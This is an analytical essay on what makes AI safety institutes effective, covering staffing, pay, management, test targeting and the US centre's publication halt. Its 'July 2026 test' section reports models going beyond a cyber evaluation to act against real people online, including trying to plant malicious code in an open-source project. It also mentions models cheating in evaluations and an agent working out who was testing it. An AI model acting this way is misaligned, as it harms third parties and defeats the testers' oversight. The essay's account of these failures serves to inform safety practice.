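Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983, the bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, largely because Dallas had a better airport. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with how the region's lenders were behaving.

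The bank lost most of its supervisors almost at once. An earlier draft of Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018) reported that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two were field supervisors, which left each of them with about 250 lenders. Later in the decade, three lenders per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

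To estimate the effect, Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in lending in this district with the change elsewhere:

effect = (after − before, in the district) − (after − before, elsewhere)

The subtraction removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as new laws or interest rates. It also accounts for lenders in the district already making slightly more risky property loans than others, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

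The share of risky property investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, after allowing for differences in local economies and lenders. By the end of 1985 the gap had grown to more than 7 points. The district's lenders also grew 15% to 21% faster and used more accounting tricks to make their finances look sound. These were big changes for an industry whose reserves against losses averaged only about 3.5% of assets.

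The local economy is unlikely to explain the rise in risky lending, even though the oil price was falling and Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Risky lending also rose in Arkansas, which produced little oil, compared with neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Ordinary commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, showed no such change.

In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week inspection, and the extra risk-taking stopped. The visitors had experience inspecting lenders but knew almost nothing about these particular ones, so general expertise was enough to do a lot of good. This is encouraging for any AI safety institute that loses its testers and might have to borrow some from another country.

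Much of the damage had been done by then. Kandrac and Schlusche attributed about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. They called the calculation behind the $5.4 billion naive. It multiplies several uncertain estimates together, so the finding that the loss of supervision added to the fund's costs is more reliable than the exact amount.

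Money mattered, although no budget cut caused the resignations. The supervisors worked for the regional bank, which the lenders owned, so their salaries did not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The supervisory fees that lenders paid fell by 33%, compared with 15% elsewhere, but this was probably because the fees partly covered the cost of inspections and there were fewer of them. Kandrac and Schlusche give no budget for the supervision division, but they say that the bank offered its staff rather meagre relocation packages, and that a government-wide order to reduce staff at the end of 1983 discouraged recruitment and prolonged the shortage.

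Better packages might have saved far more than they cost. If the bank had offered each of the 37 people who left an extra $100,000 to move, and all of them had accepted, it would have spent $3.7 million, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of the failures. This would hardly have changed the total budget, but someone would have had to realise in time how hard the staff would be to replace. The bank's president did warn, before the move, that no job market routinely supplied people with supervisory skills.

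In 2019, the US Department of Agriculture moved most jobs at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service employs economists who study farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards research grants. The department hoped the move would help it attract and keep good staff, but about three-quarters of the affected employees left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

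The Economic Research Service's permanent staff fell by 61% between September 2018 and February 2020, from 273 to 106, although its funding barely changed. Congress gave it $86.8 million a year from 2017 to 2019 and $84.8 million in 2020, a cut of 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agriculture and Related Agencies*. At a congressional hearing in October 2019, subcommittee chair Stacey Plaskett said that the agency had money for 329 employees but 214 empty posts, the Missouri radio station KFEQ (2019) reported.

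The grant-making institute's budget rose from $1.41 billion in 2018 to $1.53 billion in 2020. Most of the budget goes out in grants, so the increase is weak evidence of how much money it had for staff. About a quarter of its posts were already empty before it relocated, so the move did not cause all of its vacancies.

The effects on their work appeared quickly. *Agency Relocations* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the economists produced fewer research reports and journal articles in 2019 and 2020. They kept up the regular market forecasts required by law by giving them priority, so a count of forecasts alone would not have shown the decline. At the other agency, the median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235.

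Both agencies recovered faster than one might have expected. By late 2021 the number of research reports was back to about its old level, and the institute was processing grants faster than in any of the previous five years. The agencies still had money for salaries, so they could start hiring again as soon as they had people to run the recruitment. At first, so many managers had left that there were too few to make hiring decisions. Recruitment became easier after the department let people in some posts work from anywhere, and the institute hired 71 permanent remote workers in about nine months.

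The new staff were much less experienced. Before the move, more than four-fifths of employees at each agency had worked there for over two years. By September 2021, 66% of staff at the economists' agency and 79% at the grant-making institute had been there for two years or less. GAO counted reports and measured waiting times, so it could not tell whether the newcomers' research was as good as their predecessors' or whether they chose the right projects to fund. An AI safety institute that replaced most of its testers in two years might likewise return to its old number of evaluations before the new testers were skilled enough to notice when a model was cheating.

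The effect of relocation is harder to isolate in the Kansas City case than in the Dallas one, because staff also faced the threat of budget cuts. The Trump administration had asked Congress to cut the Economic Research Service's 2020 budget to $60.5 million, about 30% below the previous year's. Congress refused, but employees may have left partly because they expected cuts later. The acting White House chief of staff had also called the relocations a wonderful way to streamline government, which probably discouraged employees from moving.

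The department had expected to save nearly $300 million over 15 years. Agri-Pulse reported that this estimate left out the cost of hiring and training replacements, the work lost in the meantime, and the knowledge departing staff took with them.

### Competence among the people who remain

Relocations remove so many people that they can't show whether a smaller difference in staff quality would matter. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied this among US federal offices that buy services and construction work, linking the results of individual contracts to measures of each office's competence. According to their VoxEU summary, these measures came from a survey of federal employees and covered cooperation, incentives and skills.

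A simple comparison of good and bad offices would mislead, because the government may give its hardest contracts to the most competent ones. Their projects could then run late more often even though they managed them better. Decarolis and colleagues therefore used the deaths of certain kinds of employees. A death can make an office less competent, and it has nothing to do with how difficult the office's contracts are. In its simplest form, the calculation is

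effect of competence = (change in delays after a death) / (change in competence after a death)

If deaths lowered an office's competence by 2 points and lengthened its delays by 10 days, each extra point of competence would shorten delays by 5 days. The researchers made similar calculations for cost overruns and for the number of times the two sides had to renegotiate a contract. More competent offices did significantly better on all three.

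The method assumes that a death affects contracts only through competence. This is a strong assumption, because a death also leaves fewer people to do the work, which could explain some of the measured effect. A budget cut is an unlikely explanation, because the money for the post usually remains.

*Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes* (Decarolis and Iossa, 2018), an earlier version of the study, estimated that if every federal office had been as competent as NASA, which was in the top tenth, delays between 2010 and 2015 would have fallen by a total of 7.2 million days and price renegotiations by $13.5 billion. No government could raise every office to that standard quickly, so these figures are better read as a measure of how much offices differ than as a realistic saving.

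Cooperation within the office seemed especially important. An AI safety institute that spends its whole pay budget on a few famous researchers may therefore be disappointed if they don't work well with the engineers who run the tests or the officials who brief ministers.

### Whether pay is really a budget matter

Britain's higher salaries may seem to be a matter of budget rather than organisational capability, since an institute that can afford to pay more should get better people.

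There is good experimental evidence that higher pay attracts better applicants. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a recruitment drive for government jobs in Mexico that randomly assigned different salaries to different recruitment sites. Higher salaries attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they cared less about public service, and made people more likely to accept a job. People were reluctant to work far away or in poorer places, but higher pay partly made up for the disadvantages of the poorer places. This is relevant to an office that has to persuade AI experts to live in Brussels, although the Mexican recruits did not have technology companies offering them several times as much.

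The Mexican government could choose what to offer, whereas the EU AI Office has to follow the Commission's pay scales. If the Commission doubled the office's budget but kept those scales, the office could advertise twice as many jobs at salaries that many experts had already turned down. Like the invented institute, it would be unable to use the extra money to raise salaries.

Pay rules, however, stop managers from favouring their friends and help prevent disputes among officials who do similar work. An exception for AI specialists might cost the Commission only €2.4 million, but other officials would notice. If 1,000 of them won the same $70,000 increase, it would cost $70 million a year, which is more than the AI Office's set-up fund. A finance official could therefore rightly see the pay scales as a way of controlling the budget. The UK institute's experience suggests that such an exception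 can stay small, since the institute pays its technical staff far more than the Commission does but does not pay its policy staff more.

Money becomes a more serious limit when an institute competes directly with AI companies. Raising the pay of 100 British specialists from the middle of the institute's range to the middle of the companies' range would cost about £13.5 million a year, more than a fifth of its present £60 million budget. That would be difficult but possible. But technical staff at the top companies can easily earn over $1 million a year including shares, according to Transformer. Paying 100 people that much would cost about £75 million, more than the institute's whole budget. Better rules could raise European pay to the British level at little cost, but no plausible budget would allow either to match the best company offers.

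Institutes therefore need people who will accept less than they could earn elsewhere, as Leung did, and have to avoid giving them other reasons to refuse. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, the think tank that called for a larger AI Office, told Politico that the Commission needed a different administrative approach as well as more resources. His suggestions included competitive pay and secure contracts. The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts in 2027. Unless it changes its rules first, that recruitment will show how many experts it can hire with extra money alone.

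## Management, working procedures and the choice of targets

Once an institute has hired experts, it has to choose their work and settle how much they may decide for themselves. It also has to check their results before anyone relies on them. These tasks cost little compared with salaries and computers, but studies of older agencies suggest that they account for large differences in how well organisations with similar resources perform.

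### How much difference managers make

Such differences are easiest to measure where many organisations do the same thing. Russian public bodies all have to buy ordinary supplies, and some pay much more than others for the same item. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used data on 16 million purchases to find out why. They sorted the goods into narrow categories, to avoid comparing a cheap printer with an expensive one, and then split each price into parts:

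log price = product + official + organisation + everything else

Researchers could separate the effect of the official from that of the organisation because many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials. An official who pays less than others whichever organisation they buy for is responsible for the lower prices, but if everyone who buys for a particular organisation pays more, the organisation is probably responsible.

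Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variance (a measure of spread based on squared differences) in prices. If all officials and organisations had been equally good, the typical gap between a price and the average would have shrunk by roughly 22%, which is still a lot for goods that are supposed to be identical. An earlier version of the study put the share of the variance at 60%, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the method. Buyers who paid low prices also did better on measures of quality, so they weren't simply accepting worse goods or service.

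Best and colleagues also looked at a rule that favours domestic suppliers when they bid for contracts. It substantially improved purchasing, but only when ineffective officials applied it. The effect of procedures that civil services impose on all their departments may likewise depend on how well each department is run. A compulsory recruitment process could stop a badly run AI safety institute from hiring the director's friends, but it could also make a well-run institute lose its best candidate.

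Italy's social security agency moves managers between the local offices that process claims for pensions and other benefits. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used these moves to estimate how much managers affect productivity. The office does the same type of work after a new manager arrives, so a change in output per worker is probably due at least partly to the manager, unless the agency tends to send its best managers to offices that were about to improve anyway. A manager one standard deviation better than another raised productivity by 10%. One standard deviation is about the gap between an average manager and one who is better than five in six.

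Ten more technical specialists would cost the UK institute up to £6.9 million a year at its 2025/26 rate of spending. If a better manager had the same effect on its 100 or so specialists as on Italian claims offices, the improvement would be worth over a tenth of its £60 million budget.

The Italian result is less encouraging for AI safety institutes because the productivity gains came mainly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. An office that handles the same claims with 9% fewer people has raised its output per worker by 10%, but it doesn't process claims any faster. An institute that struggles to find testers would gain little from a manager who mainly caused some of them to leave, although it could spend the money saved on other testers.

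Fenizia also estimated that total output would rise by at least 6.9% if the agency reassigned its existing managers so that the better ones ran the largest and most productive offices. This fits the multiplicative model, in which good management adds more in larger organisations. A government with one outstanding manager and several AI bodies would therefore probably do best to put that person in charge of the largest.

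### Who may decide

Officials need more judgement to test an AI model, or to build a road or a well, than to process a pension claim. Rasul and Rogger studied public projects such as roads and wells in Nigeria, where many are never finished. Their *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018) combines a survey of how civil service organisations managed their staff with independent engineers' assessments of how much of each of 4,700 projects those organisations had completed.

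In the working-paper version of their study, which covered 63 organisations, Rasul and Rogger (2013) found that an increase of one standard deviation in the autonomy given to officials was associated with project completion rates 18% higher, and the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring with rates 14% lower. Officials never started 38% of the projects, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

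Rasul and Rogger suggest how monitoring could do damage. Officials have several tasks, and if managers reward one that is easy to measure, they neglect the others. For example, if an AI safety institute judged its testers by the number of models they finished, testers who gave up early on a difficult model would look the most productive.

The Nigerian findings are correlations, however, and autonomy may partly be a reward for good results, as Irving thought it was at the UK institute. Testers can also make mistakes that nobody outside would notice, whereas engineers can see when a road is unfinished. The case for giving testers autonomy is therefore weaker unless someone else checks their work.

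The UK institute has had unusual freedom from the start, most clearly in hiring. British law requires the civil service to hire on merit, through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains that the Commission allows some time-limited exceptions, and gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached it in 2024 because it wanted to hire some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who had firm expectations about the hiring process.

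Some of the exceptions went to people in important jobs. The Civil Service Commission's (2025) list for April to September 2025 includes the institute's Head of Testing, who had a 24-month temporary appointment, and its Head of Alignment. The department has to report such appointments and the regulator publishes them every six months, so the institute's use of the exemption is supervised. One drawback is that a 24-month appointment that began in spring 2025 will end in spring 2027, and the institute will then have to find another way to keep that person or start looking for a replacement.

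The department had one AI researcher when Hogarth, the institute's chair, arrived in June 2023. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, the AI Security Institute reported, citing Hogarth. The institute was also willing to give young people a lot of responsibility. Xander Davies, who led its red team, was 25 in May 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

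Freedom also meant fewer steps between a researcher and a decision. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled being asked, within days of arriving, to help word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a 2024 summit, so that the technical details were right. In a department with more layers, the draft might have reached a researcher only after the summit, if at all. Two years later, the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing may have started earlier, but someone still had to check the results and agree to release them within the week.

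Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that it succeeded because of "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent". Apart from funding, these factors are either part of organisational capability or help an institute to acquire it.

Bradley is well informed but not neutral. The Entrepreneurs Network's *The Codemakers* describes Bradley as a former member of the institute's technical staff, and people who help build an organisation tend to credit its design more than its luck. The UK institute had some luck in being located in London and in starting in the year when world leaders first became seriously worried about the technology. Bradley has since left to found an AI company and so has less reason to flatter the institute, but a start-up founder might also be inclined to favour freedom.

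The bigger problem is that Britain gained all four advantages at once, so nobody can tell from its case alone whether three would have been enough. The EU AI Office's slower hiring supports including freedom in the list, at least for recruitment.

Irving and Hogarth agree with Bradley about the value of freedom, but all three are insiders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. The Civil Service Commission's records are better evidence. They confirm that the institute hired differently, although they can't show that it tested models better as a result.

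### Choosing what to test

An institute benefits from the freedom to choose its work only if it chooses well. The Gujarat experiment suggested that inspectors achieve more when a person picks their targets than when a lottery does. Research on American workplaces has since compared several ways of picking targets.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces for dangers to workers, but has far too few inspectors to visit them all. One of its programmes listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of its inspections at random from those lists. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces that OSHA picked with those it did not. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The typical workplace on the list would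 therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection and about 24 with one.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict what would have happened if OSHA had sent the same number of inspectors to different workplaces. If it had chosen those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it would have prevented more than twice as many as it did with its existing method. Matching that with the existing method would have taken more than twice as many inspections, and presumably a much bigger budget.

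If OSHA had followed the simpler rule of inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, it would have prevented nearly as many additional injuries as if it had estimated where inspections would make the most difference. Johnson and colleagues valued the benefit of either rule at more than $1 billion over the decade they studied.

The figure of 2.4 injuries is more reliable than the doubling, because it comes from real inspections that OSHA assigned at random, while the doubling is an estimate for rules OSHA never used. If OSHA had announced one of those rules, employers who knew they were low on the list might have become careless, which would have cancelled some of the gain. Still, even half of the estimated improvement would be large for a change that requires no more inspectors.

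The UK institute has used something like the simpler rule. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained in 2024 that the institute had concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. One way to identify these in advance was by the amount of computing power used to train them, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

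This was sensible when the institute had about 30 researchers and no long record of harm to learn from. Unlike OSHA, which has years of injury reports, an AI safety institute has to guess which models could contribute to a disaster that has not happened. The OSHA study is some evidence that choosing targets by a rough estimate of danger can achieve most of the benefit.

Training is becoming a less complete guide to what a model can do, though, because a model also does better when it has more computing power to spend on the task itself. Most evaluations limit this power. *Updates on AISI's work* records the AI Security Institute's 2026 finding that raising the limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. An institute that tests the right model with too little computing power could still conclude that the model is safer than it is.

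The value of a test depends partly on how many flaws the developer would have missed, so the most dangerous model is not always the most useful one to test. Suppose one model has ten serious flaws, nine of which its developer would find without help, and another has five, of which its developer would find only one. A test that catches every flaw adds one discovery for the first model and four for the second. Institutes that always examine the most powerful model may therefore neglect weaker ones from less careful companies. But a single missed flaw in a very powerful model could do more harm than four in a weak one, so an institute also needs to estimate how much harm each flaw could do.

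The choice continues within each test. Suppose a team wants to measure how often a model succeeds at two tasks, and it can afford 400 attempts in total. The uncertainty in a measured success rate p after n attempts is about

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true rates are 50% and 98%, and the team makes 200 attempts at each task, the uncertainty is 3.5 percentage points for the first task and 1 point for the second. If the team moves 112 attempts from the second task to the first, the uncertainty falls to 2.8 points for the first and rises to only 1.5 for the second. With an even split, the team would need 624 attempts in total, or 56% more, to measure the first task as precisely. The UK institute has published a tool called optstop that uses this principle. It continues a test where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

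Irving helped to start a single team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The institute later split it into several because the risks were at different stages. Developers already had safeguards against people who wanted help with biological weapons, so testers could try to break those safeguards. Experts still disagreed about whether AI systems might escape human control, and research on that risk needed different methods. For alignment research, Irving favoured a portfolio of projects because no single one was very likely to work, an approach that a manager who demanded success from every project would discourage.

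Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them, for example by turning the institute into a research funder. The institute already funds research on a modest scale, and has given out more than £15 million in grants. Grants can pay for research that its own staff have no time to do, but experts have to read the applications, which leaves them less time for testing.

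Their own proposals would also add to the institute's workload. They would like it to help private testing firms become trusted suppliers, and to lead research in areas such as identifying and tracing AI agents. They expect that moving away from testing models before release would free some capacity, and accept that helping testing firms would need a political decision to widen the institute's job. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how useful the pre-release tests are, which is hard to judge when the institute keeps so many of the results private.

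### The July 2026 test

A well-managed institute also needs procedures for catching its own mistakes. One of the UK institute's cyber tests went wrong in late July 2026, shortly before the government described the institute as the best-resourced of its kind in the world.

The AI Security Institute ran a test 122 times with seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. In 10 of the runs, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute reported that its investigation had found no resulting harm, but that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow (*Incident Report*, 2026).

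Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, so about one in five of the institute's 43 runs of that model went wrong. The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The testers had chosen some of the conditions deliberately. They had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do, which had been common practice. The institute had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

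There were also plain mistakes. In several runs, faulty instructions made it appear that the model could finish the task only by going outside the intended limits. Nobody had told the model to leave real people alone, because earlier experience had not made this seem necessary. The institute also had no monitoring designed for the test while it ran. Its general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action.

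These failings had little to do with the size of the budget. The institute already used finely tuned controls on network access in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build them. Its staff had also published several warnings about related problems. In March they released a test of whether AI agents could break out of a closed environment. In April they reported that an agent in one of their test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, despite their initial precautions. On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, the institute announced that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

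These facts are easy to connect in hindsight. Cheating inside a simulation is different from acting against a stranger, and the institute said it had never seen a model do the latter so clearly without prompting. But the people who understood the warnings worked for the same organisation as those who set up the test. A routine for reconsidering the old risk judgement whenever a much stronger model arrived would have taken very few resources.

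Reading a sample of the results sooner could well have stopped the later incidents, though not the first. If someone had picked 10 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs at random and read the records, there was a 93% chance that at least one would have contained unsanctioned behaviour. The reader would still have had to recognise it in a long technical record.

The institute did better once the alarm sounded. Staff began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute then published an account that was unflattering in places, and said it intended to work with METR, an independent evaluation group, on an outside review. Until that review is published, most public information about the causes comes from the institute, which made the mistakes, so its claim to have "strong safety practices" in particular deserves some caution.

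The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. Staff now have to justify internet access each time, instead of allowing it by default. New monitoring can flag or block a model's actions during a test. When designing a test, staff have to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and check that the model can complete the task in the intended way. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most testing.

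An October follow-up, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), set a stricter standard, requiring future test environments to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute also began researching the episode, and by late September it had found that GPT-6 Astra took similar unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

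The repairs took about nine weeks and occupied several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's specialists in computer security. That is a considerable expense for a body with about 100 technical staff, so money was relevant. Monitoring takes engineers to build and computing power to run, and a poorer institute might have had to stop testing for longer. A larger budget before July would have prevented the incident only if someone had decided to spend it on this problem.

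Much richer organisations made similar mistakes that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems during tests, and Anthropic said its own incidents were partly due to a failure of operational security. In response, it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026). That is probably more than the UK institute's whole technical staff.

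Anthropic also said that it would require outside testers to commit to new practices, including monitoring tests continuously, keeping the test environment off the internet and confirming whether a task is possible. All three would have addressed weaknesses in the British test. Careful procedures are therefore becoming a condition of access to a model, and an institute that cannot meet that condition may lose tests that it has the money and staff to carry out.

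## Leadership, independence and political support

An institute with good testers and careful procedures still depends on the government that owns it. In June 2026, according to press reports, White House officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The centre lost two directors that spring and summer, but its funding did not fall. Its case therefore helps separate the effects of money from those of leadership and political support.

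### The US centre from 2025 to 2026

The US centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. That June the Commerce Department changed the centre's name and purpose. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. NIST now describes the centre as the AI industry's main government contact for testing. The centre leads unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

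Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House forced Burns out four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the administration was feuding with. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over within weeks.

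On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Within a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. The centre kept testing models privately. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources.

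Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, in which it had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a department official called the appointment an interim arrangement from the outset. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre.

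Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors, which conflict with the department's account of Fall's departure. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the reasons for the dismissals and the block on reports, and how the department would deal with advanced Chinese models while the centre had no permanent head. No reply appears to be public.

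Five Democratic senators had written to the administration ten days earlier about a different matter. They wanted to know how the government decided to restrict access to certain American models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA on 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

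In November, former officials described a looser arrangement in which the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre still had no permanent director and had lost other staff, though nobody seems to have published a count.

### What the centre stopped publishing

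The centre released a 21-page report on a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), after the June instruction, so the Associated Press overstated the halt when it reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The report is dated 8 July but gives the developer's market value on 17 July, so the centre must have finished this version more than five weeks after news of the halt.

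CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and three days after Fall resigned. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

The centre has kept publishing guidance too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices cover monitoring, shutting an agent down and telling the public afterwards. By early December NIST was also asking for comments on the centre's draft guidance on measuring uplift from AI.

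| Publication | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | September 2025 | Assessment |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Tested November 2025 | Assessment |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Assessment |
| *Officials order a halt* | *By 9 June 2026* | |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Assessment |
| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | July 2026, updated August | Assessment |
| Incident practices, with NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Guidance |
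| Measuring uplift (draft) | Open for comment until February 2027 | Guidance |

All five assessments, including the three published before the halt, are of Chinese models, though the centre has also published figures on American models for comparison. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. The focus on Chinese models suggests that the centre may have permission to write about them, perhaps because Trump's own AI plan called for it to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". Or officials may have relaxed the halt after Budd's letter. The administration has not said which explanation, if either, is correct.

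Khanna's main complaint about publication was also narrower than the news coverage suggested. Under the AI plan, the centre was supposed to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and Khanna objected that recent evaluations left this out. The GLM-5.2 report covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on propaganda.

NIST's news list shows no new model assessment since that of Kimi K3 in July, a gap of more than four months. On its own, this gap is weak evidence of a ban, because the list is incomplete (it omits GLM-5.2) and about five months passed between the tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The case for a ban depends mostly on reports of what officials told the centre in June.

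### Money, leadership or a decision not to publish

A funding cut can't explain why officials told the centre to stop publishing this year. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brought this year's total to about $15 million.

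The loan also explains why Transformer put British funding at almost six times American funding, rather than eight times. Transformer added that the UK institute had more than three times the staff. If the UK institute still had about 250 people, as it did in September 2025, the American centre had at most about 83.

A shortage of money could still limit how much the centre finds. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered and none from the American centre. More staff and computing power might have changed that. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", because people with the necessary skills can easily earn more at companies. But the centre may also have found flaws that the companies or the government chose not to credit to it publicly. A long-standing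 shortage would explain low output better than it would explain a sudden instruction to withhold finished reports, which cost almost nothing to put online.

The timing doesn't fit the turnover of directors well either. The centre published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation within weeks of Burns's dismissal, and its Kimi K3 assessment within days of Fall's resignation. The instruction to stop came in between, when the centre had a director. Its testers could evidently do careful work throughout. For the GLM-5.2 report, they ran the model on their own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly.

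Unstable leadership probably did harm in less visible ways. A director who is two months into the job and regarded by the department as temporary is poorly placed to argue with the National Cyber Director. Raman has to divide his time between the centre and the rest of NIST. Burns's dismissal may also discourage good candidates. Few people outside the leading AI companies have hands-on experience of the most advanced models, so a government that rejects people for having worked at one loses a good part of an already small pool of candidates.

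That leaves a decision not to publish, which fits the evidence best, though the evidence is thinner than the number of people repeating the claim suggests. Budd and Khanna both cited the Wall Street Journal's report, so their letters do not confirm it independently. The White House spokeswoman quoted in that report praised Cairncross and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The administration has also been secretive about AI testing in other ways. By early November it had refused to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite agreeing in September to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

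Officials may have had a good reason for the halt, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. The UK institute withholds some of its findings for the same reason. This risk would justify removing dangerous details from a report, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a table of scores, because the companies' own documents already include many such tables.

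In the minimum function, permission to publish is another input that nothing else can replace. If officials refuse permission for a report, the public doesn't get it, whether the centre has $10 million or $100 million, though government departments may still get the full benefit of the same test. In that case, the bigger budget that some members of Congress propose would pay for more and better private tests, but outsiders would learn nothing from them.

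### Working closer to the White House

Even the private tests appear to have had little influence. This summer the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that the centre played only a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended more on a contest between advisers who had influence with the president.

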